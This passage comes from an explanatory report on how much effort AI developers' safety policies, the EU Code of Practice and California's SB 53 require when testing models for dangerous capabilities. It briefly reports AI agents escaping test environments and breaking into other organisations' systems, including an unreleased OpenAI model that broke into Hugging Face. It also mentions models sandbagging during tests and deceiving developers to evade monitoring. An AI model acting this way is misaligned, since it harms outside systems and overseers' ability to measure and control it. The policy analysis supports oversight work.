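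The token rule lets testers stop at the model's context length, even if the score is still rising. Context length is the amount of text a model can work with at once, and it is usually far below the 50 million tokens that AISI has allowed on hacking tasks. The other stopping point, when the score levels off, is stricter and perhaps impractical, since none of the models in those tests had levelled off by 50 million tokens.

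Meta is less firm about modifying the model for testing. It "may" fine-tune on relevant tasks or build a helpful-only version. If it might release the weights or let customers fine-tune the model, it "will" train the model in the relevant domain to try to find an upper bound. OpenAI makes a similar distinction. Both leave a gap if someone steals the weights, because the thief could fine-tune a model that the company hadn't committed to testing this way. For cybersecurity, Meta assesses internal-only models as base models, and adds scaffolding and tools only when assessing models it offers through its apps or API. But internal models can do damage too, as the unreleased OpenAI model did when it broke into Hugging Face.

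Meta also sets a numerical threshold for its first cybersecurity screen, a set of simple hacking challenges. The score is the model's chance of solving a challenge at least once in ten independent attempts, without hints. If the model scores below 75% in every category, Meta concludes that the cyber risk is moderate or lower. If each attempt has the same chance of success, a 75% score corresponds to about 13% per attempt. The cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, since a few more attempts could raise a model's score above it, but Meta states the number of attempts, so readers can dispute it. A model that reaches 75% in any category gets a provisional "high" rating, and Meta will not go ahead with that deployment until harder tests are complete.

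Meta promises that its published reports will include details about elicitation and the "time and resources spent". Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI commits to disclosing effort in this way. Meta may redact trade secrets, and it doesn't promise any particular figure, such as a token count.

### G42 can clear a model by comparison

G42 says its evaluations "will" use techniques such as prompt engineering, fine-tuning and tool use to improve performance, overcome refusals and avoid underestimating a model. This is a firm commitment to reasonable methods, but G42 doesn't say how much of each is enough. It may also test models built for Arabic or Hindi in those languages, a sensible precaution that the other clauses don't mention.

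According to the text that METR quoted, G42 also presumes that its model is below a threshold if it scores lower on relevant open benchmarks than another organisation's model that is "definitively below" that threshold. This saves work, and it is fair if both models were elicited equally well, but the presumption doesn't require matching conditions. Suppose the other model scored 60% with tools and several attempts, while G42's scored 55% on a single attempt with no tools. With the same help, G42's model might have reached 65%, but G42 could still presume that it was below the threshold.

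### What silence means when a policy relies on a score

Magic and xAI relied more heavily on benchmark thresholds than most other developers. A threshold means little unless the company also specifies how it will run the test, though it looks stricter than a promise to try hard because anyone can see whether a score is above or below it.

Magic said it would add a full system of dangerous-capability evaluations to its policy once a model scored above 50% on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, at the end of a training run. It would do this before much further development. The score mattered more than usual because it decided whether Magic needed those evaluations at all. A model that solved 48% of the problems on its first try could well pass 50% with a second try or a better prompt, but the trigger as METR quoted it doesn't mention the number of tries or the prompt.

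xAI's limits had a different problem. In xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), from August of that year, the company set out quantitative thresholds that it "may utilize". METR quotes two. The model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on a biology and chemistry benchmark, and its dishonesty rate had to be below 1 in 2 on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. Both measure how a model behaves. A model could know exactly how to make a chemical weapon and pass the first test by declining to explain.

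Effort still matters in a refusal test, because the tester has to try to get past the refusals. If testers ask each question once, in plain words, they learn how the model responds to a careless attacker. Suppose a model has a 4% chance of answering each rewording of a restricted request, independently of the others. It would pass xAI's limit, but someone who tried 50 wordings would have an 87% chance of getting at least one answer. Weak testing helps the developer under either kind of limit, by keeping a capability score below Magic's trigger or the number of harmful answers below xAI's ceiling.

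xAI's policy has changed twice since August 2025. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), dated 31 December and written to comply with California's SB 53, still outlined quantitative thresholds. The version that took effect on 30 June 2026 has no fixed limits. By then xAI's affairs were part of SpaceX's, and Swift (2026), in *SpaceX US securities filing reveals xAI details, insight into AI regulatory risks*, describes a SpaceX share-offering document that covers the legal risks around xAI's chatbot, Grok.

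In the June text, xAI (2026) says it conducts "state-of-the-art model evaluations", much as OpenAI does in its document for regulators. It says these may include methods such as red-teaming and uplift studies, but it includes no elicitation clause and doesn't promise to fine-tune, build scaffolds or test a version without refusals. xAI does say it will add safety margins of unspecified size and consider how robust and reliable its evaluation methods were. The latter gives a reviewer a reason to discount a weak test.

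xAI has replaced numbers that were easy to check but measured the wrong thing with a judgement that could take effort into account but is hard to check. The new text covers dangerous capabilities more broadly and is probably the better policy, but it doesn't close the gap that METR found.

### Policies without capability thresholds

Naver planned to evaluate its systems for loss-of-control risks every quarter, or sooner if performance had increased sixfold. It suggested that computing power could serve as an indicator of performance. Poor prompting cannot distort a measure of computing power, but the measure misses improvements made after training. Most of the techniques in Davidson and colleagues' survey each improved performance by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, so one good technique could bring a model most of the way to Naver's sixfold threshold without changing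 the measured compute. Quarterly evaluations would limit how long such an improvement went unnoticed, provided that testers used the technique.

Cohere's policy dealt mainly with harms such as malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs. The risk of these harms depends mostly on how often a product generates harmful output, so a standard for finding a model's maximum ability matters less, at least until Cohere builds a model that could help someone cause a catastrophe.

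*Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) explains that NVIDIA sorts models by intended use, type of capability and autonomy, and gives frontier models the highest risk category. NVIDIA will stress-test models against "extreme but plausible scenarios", which hints at a standard for testing but doesn't specify what testers must do. The policy, which applies from August 2025, also states that NVIDIA is not developing any frontier models. It defines these as models that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing ones, so a model that only equalled the best would not count.

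On 4 June 2026 NVIDIA released Nemotron 3 Ultra, which NVIDIA (2026) describes as "frontier-scale". That may refer only to its size, so it doesn't prove the model meets the policy's definition. But NVIDIA publishes the weights of its Nemotron models and cannot take them back if its tests miss a capability, so it would be especially useful for the policy to say how much effort those tests require.

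### The wordings side by side

The table gives the latest dated text for most developers. For G42, Magic, Naver and Cohere, it uses the wording that METR quoted in December 2025, which the companies may have revised since.

| Developer and text | Yardstick | Firmness | Named means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | None | "Will" put in "significant effort" | None |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | The adversary in its threat model | "Intended to approximate" | Highest settings, low-refusal version, best scaffolds; fine-tuning if it releases weights |
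| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Systems people will probably build | "Seek to" | Scaffolding, inference compute |
| Microsoft, February 2026 | Resources of relevant attackers | "Should" match them | Fine-tuning, or prompting and scaffolding |
| Amazon, February 2025 | The model's "outer bounds" | "Will" test | None |
| Meta, April 2026 | Best practices, given the planned deployment | "Will" for agents and open weights, "may" for other fine-tuning | Scaffolds, token budget, fine-tuning, helpful-only version |
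| G42, 2025 | None | "Will" | Prompting, fine-tuning, tools |
| xAI, June 2026 | State of the art, for evaluations in general | States it as current practice | None |
| NVIDIA, August 2025 | "Extreme but plausible scenarios" | "Will" stress-test | None |
| Magic, Naver, Cohere, 2025 | None | No promise | None |

Developers may also make promises outside their own policies. According to an encyclopedia article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Amazon, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral have signed the EU Code, and xAI has signed its safety chapter. All four have therefore accepted the chapter's elicitation standard for the models it covers, regardless of what their own policies leave out. Meta had declined to sign as of January 2026, so its commitments in Europe depend more on its own framework.

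None of the twelve policies METR lists comes from a Chinese developer. But in March 2025 METR mentioned similar documents from IBM and Samsung that it had not counted, so a company missing from the list may still have made a promise.

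## What does the EU Code of Practice require?

Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI promise to test their most advanced models with "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation". The chapter's glossary defines the main terms. Since August 2026, a regulator has been able to demand evidence of this testing.

### How the Code relates to the AI Act

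The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk". These are models at the frontier of capability that could cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. The experts who drafted the Code's safety chapter assumed these duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the text, *Safety & Security Chapter*.

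Article 55 of the Act has applied since 2 August 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, providers must evaluate these models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", and must conduct and document adversarial testing, in which testers attack the model or try to misuse it. The sentence doesn't mention elicitation. A good protocol would arguably include good prompts and enough computing power, but a provider could run a leading benchmark once, with a plain prompt, and argue that it had used a state-of-the-art tool.

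The Code closes that gap for companies that sign it. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, turns Article 55 into ten commitments, with the detail on testing in an appendix. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission describes the Code as voluntary and accepts it as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. But the drafters wrote that following the Code is not "conclusive evidence" that a company has complied with the Act.

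The text dates from 10 July 2025, and the Commission's page showed no later version in September 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026, but its opening recitals concern other matters, such as high-risk systems, staff training and fake intimate images. In September, the Commission still presented the safety chapter as a way to comply with Article 55.

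### The effort clause, step by step

Under Appendix 3.2 of the Code, signatories "will ensure" that their evaluations reach at least a state-of-the-art level of elicitation, by using at least state-of-the-art techniques. That wording is much firmer than Google DeepMind's "seek to". Because the standard covers the level of elicitation as well as the techniques, a team that uses state-of-the-art techniques badly has not met it.

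The Code requires elicitation techniques that "minimise the risk of under-elicitation" and the risk that the model deceives its testers, for instance by sandbagging. Taken alone, "minimise" would require testers to keep going indefinitely. The limit therefore has to come from the state of the art, so testers may stop once they have matched the best current work.

The Code names several means of finding a model's capabilities: adapting test-time compute, rate limits (caps on how often someone can query the model), scaffolding and tools, and carrying out fine-tuning and prompt engineering. It introduces this list with "such as" rather than "including", which the glossary defines as introducing a required minimum. A signatory may therefore skip fine-tuning if it can reach the state of the art some other way.

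The Code sets two minimum requirements. The first is that signatories "match" the elicitation abilities of the "misuse actors" in their risk scenarios. Anthropic's abandoned clause and Microsoft's current one are similar, but they let testers use fewer resources than an attacker would and extrapolate from the results.

Each signatory writes its own scenarios, which is the requirement's weak point. Measure 2.2 requires only that they be "appropriate" in number and detail. A company whose scenarios involve a lone amateur will have to match much less effort than one whose scenarios involve a funded team.

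The Code does describe a funded team in its rules on protecting models from theft. It defines "non-state external threats" as groups roughly equal to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. Signatories have to take such groups into account in their security. At about $10 a run, the average cost AISI reported for its longest hacking attempts in March 2026, that budget would pay for around 100,000 runs if the group spent it on nothing else. The Code does not apply this definition to elicitation, where it would have given reviewers a figure to check against.

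For some risks there may be no attacker to match. The Code names four risks that every signatory must assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people's behaviour or beliefs

If a model escapes human control by itself, there is no misuse actor, so testers have to rely on the general standard and the second minimum.

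The second minimum is to test the model as it is expected to be used, with equivalent scaffolding and tools. Signatories have to consider the products they plan for the model, as well as any existing products they know of that run on similar models, unless they can rule out a similar use of their own. So a developer cannot test its model only as a chatbot without tools if it knows that rivals' models already work as coding agents with a command line and cannot rule out that customers will use its own model the same way.

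If the likely product and the likely attack require different tests, a signatory must cover both, whereas Google DeepMind's clause doesn't specify whether both are required. For example, a signatory might give the model the tools of a commercial product and also remove its refusals, as an attacker would. Doing so meets only the minimum, because the Code also requires signatories to work at the state of the art.

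### How the definitions rank

The glossary defines model elicitation as technical work to systematically enhance a model so that testers can accurately measure the full range of capabilities that "can likely be attained". The definition also covers the model's propensities (tendencies to behave in certain ways), affordances (such as access to tools) and effects.

The word "likely" limits the full range to results that someone has a realistic prospect of getting, rather than the best result anyone could ever get. This is a more workable target than Amazon's "outer bounds", because a company can produce evidence about what is likely. But the definition doesn't specify who is trying to get the results or how long they have. The same person is likely to get better results with a year and a custom scaffold than with a weekend.

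Three other terms set the level of effort.

| Term | Meaning in the glossary | Place in the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Best practice | The methods that providers of the most advanced models accept as best at a given time | Lowest |
| State of the art | The forefront of relevant research, governance and technology | Above best practice |
| Appropriate | Whatever is suitable and necessary for the purpose | Any level, including methods beyond the state of the art |

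Best practice depends on what the companies accept. If every large developer gave its models ten attempts at a hacking task and thought this sufficient, ten attempts would be best practice. But the state of the art covers research by anyone, including academics and government institutes, so a signatory cannot defend a weak test by showing that its competitors' tests are just as weak. AISI's published work on token budgets would be good evidence of the state of the art in cybersecurity.

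"Appropriate" is more flexible, because a method at any of the levels can be appropriate if it serves its purpose. The Code uses this word for risk scenarios and safety margins but requires "at least" the state of the art for elicitation, so it is stricter about how hard testers try than about which attacker they assume.

Under this ranking, if every provider adopted the best known technique, it would become best practice. The state of the art is by definition beyond best practice, so no signatory could then meet that standard. The drafters asked for the Code to be read in light of its aim of assessing and reducing risk, and on that reading the best known technique would surely be enough. A technique that one company has invented and kept secret is a harder problem, because it may be at the forefront of technology but rivals who do not know about it cannot match it.

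### A margin for what testers miss

Measure 4.1 requires signatories to define measurable tiers of model capability for each of the four named risks. At least one tier must be above the model's current level. These tiers work like the capability thresholds in company policies.

When a signatory decides whether a risk is acceptable, it must add a safety margin that accounts for uncertainty in the assessment. The first example of such uncertainty in the Code is under-elicitation, the amount by which an attacker could beat the testers' best result (*g* in the discussion of company policies). Signatories must also allow for improvements in the model after the assessment.

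The Code sets no size for the margin, which only has to be "appropriate for the systemic risk". A company could estimate it using the Code's second example, the historical accuracy of similar assessments, by checking how far outsiders later exceeded its own scores on earlier models. Suppose that on five models they did so by 4, 6, 9, 12 and 15 percentage points. A margin equal to the average, 9.2 points, would have been too small for two of the five. A margin of 15 points would have covered them all, but the gap on the next model could be larger.

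These choices matter because signatories may proceed with development, release or use only if they find the risks acceptable. Anthropic is a signatory, so at least for the models the chapter covers, it has accepted a rule similar to the pause commitment it dropped from its own policy.

### What the AI Office gets to see

Signatories send two main documents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The first is a Framework, which describes how the company manages risk in general and needs to describe its methods only at a high level. METR (2025) mapped a framework document to the Code and covered elicitation in a single line, which calls for state-of-the-art techniques to avoid underestimating a model's capabilities.

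The second document, the Model Report, has to be much more specific. Under Measure 7.3, signatories must describe how they elicited the model and provide all evaluation results that help to explain its risks. They have to compare scores across model versions and test settings. They also have to compare the model's risks with safeguards in place to its risks when "fully elicited", and describe the access and resources the testers had.

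For each relevant evaluation, the report must include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. Readers can use these to spot runs in which the model refused the task, misunderstood the format or ran out of time. Five samples would have a 67% chance of including at least one such run if 20% of runs were affected, but only a 23% chance if 5% were. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and fifty would raise that 23% chance to 92%.

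The AI Office is supposed to have the report by the time the model goes on the market. If it considers a signatory to be acting in good faith, the signatory may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late. The interim version has to justify the release and describe the safety margins, but it can leave out the description of elicitation, so the AI Office could learn how the testers worked as late as three weeks after the release.

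Under Measure 10.1, the AI Office can also request a detailed description of a signatory's evaluations, which the signatory must keep for at least ten years after the model's release. A signatory that relies on a method as state of the art must keep a record of why it chose that method. If an official asks why a company stopped testing at 5 million tokens, for example, the company should be able to give its documented reasons.

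The public sees far less than the AI Office does. Signatories publish summaries of their Frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and may remove sensitive commercial information. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is a public summary, which may be why it gives little detail about effort. The version OpenAI gave the AI Office may contain more.

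### Keeping the tests up to date

Under Measure 7.6, signatories must update a Model Report if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined their case for release. The listed grounds include a material advance in the state of the art in evaluation methods, and a material change in the model's capabilities through further training, new tools or more inference compute.

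For an update, a company must repeat the full risk assessment, except for the parts that remain valid. This goes further than OpenAI's promise to watch for new techniques and reassess its evaluations as needed. The words "materially" and "reasonable grounds" are still open to interpretation. For example, a company might accept that a new scaffold adds 5 points to a test score but deny that this undermines its conclusion.

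Signatories must also update the reports on their most capable models on the market at least every six months. They can skip an update if the model has not changed, if they will release a more capable one within a month, or if the model qualifies as similarly safe to an earlier one. The first exception does not account for outsiders getting better at using an unchanged model. In that case, only the general duty to respond to new evidence applies.

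### Staff, computing power and 20 business days

Under Appendix 3.4, members of a testing team should combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk in question. Examples of suitable qualifications include a relevant PhD, having designed a widely used evaluation, or three years of work in the field.

The Code requires that testers have adequate access to the model, including, where appropriate, a version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model. They must also have enough computing power for long runs, parallel runs and repeats, and engineers to find the software bugs and refusals that "might lead to artificially lowered capability estimates". For example, gpt-oss scored zero in Wallace and colleagues' biology test purely because of refusals.

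The Code's only figure for effort is a length of time. It gives "at least 20 business days" as an appropriate period, for most risks and methods, to design or adapt the tests, fix them, run them and analyse the results. This is an example, not a rule, and a slow team could use up the time without finding much of what the model can do. Still, an outsider could easily compare the figure with a company's actual schedule, and a company that allowed only five days would need to explain why. None of the company policies covered earlier contains a comparable figure for time.

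The same standards apply to outside testers. Signatories must involve qualified independent evaluators before release and give them adequate time, access and information. They can go without if the model counts as similarly safe to an earlier one, or if they searched early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found nobody suitable. In the second case, they must treat the lack of outside testing as an additional uncertainty when they judge the risk.

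After a model's release, signatories must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to its most capable version on the market and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories normally cannot delay publication of the findings for more than 30 business days. These rules are probably the Code's best protection against under-elicitation, because an outside team with a better scaffold could show directly that the company's score was too low.

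The Code also limits how far a company can replace testing with monitoring. OpenAI leans towards monitoring for harmful manipulation, but as a signatory it has to both test and monitor, because manipulation is one of the four risks the Code names.

### Lighter tests and exceptions

The full elicitation standard applies to full risk assessments, which a signatory must carry out before it places a model on the market and again when a Model Report needs updating. At other times, Measure 1.2 allows "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automated tests, at points the signatory chooses. These do not have to follow Appendix 3, so they can fall short of the state of the art.

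Lighter tests save effort on models that are still changing every week. But they also help a company decide whether to test further, which creates the same problem as Microsoft's benchmark screening. If a weak test finds nothing, the company may not run a stronger one until release, and release could be a long way off for a model it uses only internally. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased.

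Appendix 2 contains a second exception, for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must either have been on the market before July 2025 or have passed a full assessment. The signatory must know enough about the reference model and must not foresee a materially different risk scenario for the new model. The new model must also score no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless differences.

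This is tighter than the similar rule in G42's policy. The benchmarks must be at least state of the art, and signatories must run them under the measure that sets the ordinary testing standard and refers to Appendix 3. Signatories must also include a wide enough margin for measurement error. A poorly prompted run should therefore not qualify, although a company could cite the word "lightweight" to argue otherwise.

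A model that passes this comparison is exempt from some duties, including external evaluation and six-monthly reports. The appendix does not expressly waive state-of-the-art elicitation. Its bigger weakness is that reference models from before July 2025 count as safe without having gone through the Code's tests, unless there are reasonable grounds to think otherwise.

The last exception is in recital (a), in the introduction to the Code's principles. It allows less than the state of the art if a "less advanced" method can conclusively rule out systemic risk. This makes sense for a small model that fails even the easiest biology questions after fine-tuning. The exception should be almost useless for a model close to a threshold, because the company would first have to show that better elicitation could not change the result. Appendix 3.2 does not repeat the exception, so a company that relied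 on it would be using a general principle to weaken a specific promise.

Small and medium-sized companies may also put less detail in their Model Reports, including about elicitation. This exemption does not change the elicitation they have to do.

### From the first draft to the final text

The experts published a first draft of the Code in November 2024, a second in December and a third in March 2025. The change most relevant to effort came in the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which removed key performance indicators, measures that would show whether a signatory had kept a commitment. It also strengthened the reporting duties and told readers not to expect indicators in the final version.

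The July text follows that choice and sets no minimum number of attempts, token budget or share of training compute. Signatories must instead meet a general standard and explain to the AI Office how they met it. The drafters also cut the number of commitments for the most advanced models from 16 in March to 10 in July.

There is a good case for leaving numbers out, because a token budget that looked generous in early 2025 would have been far too small for the hacking tests that AISI ran a year later. A company could have met it while missing most of what its model could do. Anthropic gave a similar reason when it dropped its own 1% figure. The drawback is that a regulator can't settle whether a company has done enough by checking a number, so someone at the AI Office has to know what good elicitation looks like and be willing to argue about it.

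The drafters seem to have seen this difficulty. In their July 2025 statement they asked the AI Office to publish continuing guidance on how to comply as the technology develops, and suggested updating the chapter regularly, for example every two years. They called for 100 staff in the AI safety unit and warned that it was "nobody's job" there to scan the frontier of AI development. This is a serious gap because the office has to enforce a standard defined by that frontier.

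Since then, the AI Office has held a workshop on the qualifications and independence of outside evaluators, described in the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. In the Commission's *Call for participants*, it sought expert advice on embedded evaluations, a term that usually refers to evaluators working inside a company. It also chairs a taskforce of signatories that is meant to make them apply the Code consistently. Any of these could lead to a shared view of state-of-the-art elicitation, but none has that as its stated subject.

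### Who has signed, and what binds the others

In September 2026 the Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the safety chapter, which contains the elicitation clause. Seven of the twelve developers in METR's December 2025 comparison have therefore accepted that clause. The other five (Meta, NVIDIA, G42, Magic and Naver) were not on the list, nor were the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba.

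Signing matters most for companies whose own policies make weak commitments on elicitation effort, such as Amazon and xAI, which have now promised state-of-the-art elicitation. The chapter has no practical effect on many of the smaller signatories because they do not make models with systemic risk.

A company that has not signed the Code still has to obey Article 55 if it offers such a model in the EU. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it needs to demonstrate compliance by other means. Meta, for example, could point to the scaffolds and token budgets in its own framework. The Code's glossary defines "state of the art" as going beyond best practice, but Meta would not be bound by that definition and could argue for a less demanding one.

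That argument might not succeed. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the safety chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test their models. The Commission has endorsed the Code and will probably use it as a reference when it assesses other approaches. But the Code does not bind non-signatories, and a court might read Article 55 more narrowly.

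### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission could not enforce these rules during their first year. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The maximum fine is 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Providers have extra time, until 2 August 2027, to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

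The AI Office's power to evaluate models could matter most for elicitation. The Office can criticise the method in a company's report, but it can't easily show from the report alone that the method missed a capability. If it tests the model itself and gets a much higher score, the company has to explain the difference. Getting such a score would require the Office, or experts working for it, to be at least as good at elicitation as the company.

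The Commission first used its new powers in August, when it asked leading developers for information on cybersecurity, safety and copyright (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). In October the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). The same article cites a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office had found the documents insufficient.

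External evaluation is the topic closest to elicitation, because outside testers have to meet the same standard as the company's own testers. But the inquiry began with agents that escaped from test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. Formal proceedings could open in December 2026 or slip to January, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies.

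Any proceedings could still examine how much effort OpenAI put into finding its model's capabilities. Bloomberg's sources suggested the incidents might count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. OpenAI has admitted it underestimated its model, so investigators would have reason to ask how it tested those capabilities.

Some lawyers argue that the Commission cannot go that far, because the AI Act exempts research and both incidents happened during testing. Under the Code, companies should assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release, but a voluntary code cannot extend the Act. If the lawyers are right, the Commission could penalise weak elicitation only once a company puts the model on the market, and a developer could use a powerful model internally for months before then.

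## What do California and New York require?

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large AI developers to publish a frontier AI framework and follow it. Neither law specifies how much effort a developer must put into finding a model's capabilities. But if a developer commits to a level of effort in its framework, the state's attorney general can sue it for breaking that commitment.

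California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), Governor Gavin Newsom signed it after vetoing a broader bill, SB 1047. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Both laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the EU's figure. A developer must publish a framework if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The count of operations includes fine-tuning but not the computing done when the model is used. A model trained with fewer operations is therefore outside both laws, even if it would be dangerous when given a large token budget.

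### SB 53 requires a description and leaves the effort open

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a framework to describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects. The closest to elicitation is "defining and assessing thresholds" that the developer uses to judge whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. Others include safeguards, outside assessors, and the risks of using a model internally. The list doesn't mention fine-tuning, scaffolding, computing power or repeated attempts, and it sets no standard of effort, such as matching a realistic attacker or the state of the art.

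Suppose a developer wrote that before each release it runs three public benchmarks, once each, with the default prompt, and treats a score above 80% on any of them as reaching its threshold. This testing would be a poor way to look for dangerous capabilities, but the description would arguably satisfy the requirement to describe how the developer defines and assesses thresholds.

The definition of catastrophic risk narrows what developers have to look for. It covers a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must do at least one of the following:

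- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

The second item doesn't cover a hacker who directs a model step by step, so a developer could limit its SB 53 cybersecurity thresholds to attacks that a model carries out by itself. Those attacks are long tasks with many steps, and AISI's hacking tests suggest that testing with a small token budget can badly understate a model's ability to complete such tasks.

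SB 53 does not define "foreseeable", so a developer that had barely tested its model might argue that it could not have foreseen the danger. This defence might well fail, because courts usually ask what a reasonable person would have anticipated.

California's act uses the word "elicit" only in its definition of a critical safety incident, which it repeats in its rules on whistleblowers. Developers must report these incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. They include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. The definition exempts deception in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". This is sensible, because otherwise a developer that tested thoroughly for deception would have to report its own successful tests. But the exemption doesn't require anyone to run such a test.

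The legislature came closer to a general standard in the act's opening findings, where it wrote that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks. Findings do not create duties, but the act also requires courts to interpret it liberally in line with its purposes. The attorney general could use both passages to argue for a strict reading of an unclear promise, but probably not to add a promise the developer never made.

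### Best practices that a developer need not adopt

The first of the ten subjects is how the developer approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices" into its framework. This seems to bring an outside standard of effort into the law, but the verb "approaches" weakens it, because a developer could say that it reads new guidance and adopts whatever it finds useful.

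There is also little consensus for developers to adopt. The Frontier Model Forum recommends matching relevant adversaries, but developers' own policies set very different standards. If companies did agree on a low level of effort, SB 53 has no higher standard, like the EU Code's "state of the art", that would take precedence.

The item could matter more if the industry agreed on a specific method. For example, the main developers could endorse a rule that testers must raise the token budget until the score stops rising or the cost exceeds what a relevant attacker could pay. A company that included this rule in its framework would have to follow it, while one that left it out would at least have to explain the omission when describing its approach to best practices, or risk a complaint that its framework was incomplete.

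*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report by Ziosi, Singer and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, treats the level of detail in frameworks as one of the choices California still has to make in implementing SB 53. It describes the law as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies verify their claims. Claims about elicitation are much harder to verify if a framework says only that the company tests its models carefully.

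### How a company's own words become binding

A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework, and failure to comply is a violation in itself. How much this matters for elicitation depends on the framework's wording. If a developer promises 30 attempts at each hacking task and its testers stop after 10, the attorney general can prove the breach from the test records. If it promises "significant effort", as Anthropic does in its voluntary policy, the attorney general has to establish how much effort is significant, and the company's own experts will probably dispute it. With a clause like Google DeepMind's, proof that the tests were weak might not be enough, because the company promised only to seek a result.

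The duty covers the document that serves as the company's framework, which may not be its best-known safety policy. OpenAI, for example, now uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* as that document, so it could break the more detailed effort clause in its *Preparedness Framework* and still comply with the document that SB 53 enforces.

The prohibition on false statements is broader and applies to any document. No frontier developer may make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. If a developer wrote in a system card that testers had used the best scaffolds available when they had used a basic one, the attorney general could challenge the statement even if the developer's framework didn't mention scaffolds.

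The same rule gives developers a reason to report only that their tests did not find a capability, rather than claim that the model lacks it. If a developer made that claim and outsiders soon found the capability with ordinary tools, the developer would have to explain why it had been so confident.

A developer has a defence if the statement was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. A team that sincerely believed its result after one careless run would meet the first condition but might fail the second. A court deciding what was reasonable could look at published research, such as AISI's findings on token budgets, and ask why the developer had ignored it. The reasonableness condition is the closest thing in SB 53 to an outside standard of effort, but it applies only when a developer makes a claim, so a company can avoid it by claiming less.

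The defence also covers only statements. The act has no equivalent defence for failing to follow a framework, so a developer that honestly misread its own commitment could still be liable for breaking it.

### Changes, summaries and secret records

A company that makes a "material modification" to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. Removing an effort clause would surely be material if the company relied on the clause to decide whether a model had reached a threshold. Changing "will" to "seek to" is less clearly material, though it can make the clause much harder to enforce.

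Within the 30 days, a company could weaken a clause, release a model under the new wording and only then explain the change. The attorney general could reply that the published framework was binding until the company replaced it, but the act does not settle the point. It also sets no standard for the justification, so "We updated our approach to reflect our experience" might be enough. Because companies have to justify improvements as well as cuts, the rule doesn't specifically discourage weakening a framework, but it does make an unannounced change riskier.

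The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a large developer to publish summaries when it releases a new or substantially modified model. These cover its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the involvement of outside evaluators and the other steps it took to follow its framework, and they can appear in a system card. The section encourages but does not require disclosures that match or exceed industry best practice. A developer can comply without publishing a token budget, a number of attempts or a description of its scaffold. It may also redact trade secrets if it keeps the original for five years and describes what kind of information it removed and why, as far as secrecy allows.

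Developers also partly decide when a new report is needed, because they must describe how they determine that a model is "substantially modified". More training could qualify. A better scaffold that anyone can download changes what people can do with a model without changing the model, so a developer could reasonably decide that it requires no new report. The EU Code is clearer, because its duty to update reports expressly covers new tools.

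The public may see nothing about models that a company uses internally. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any catastrophic-risk assessments of these models every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The summaries are confidential and exempt from public-records requests.

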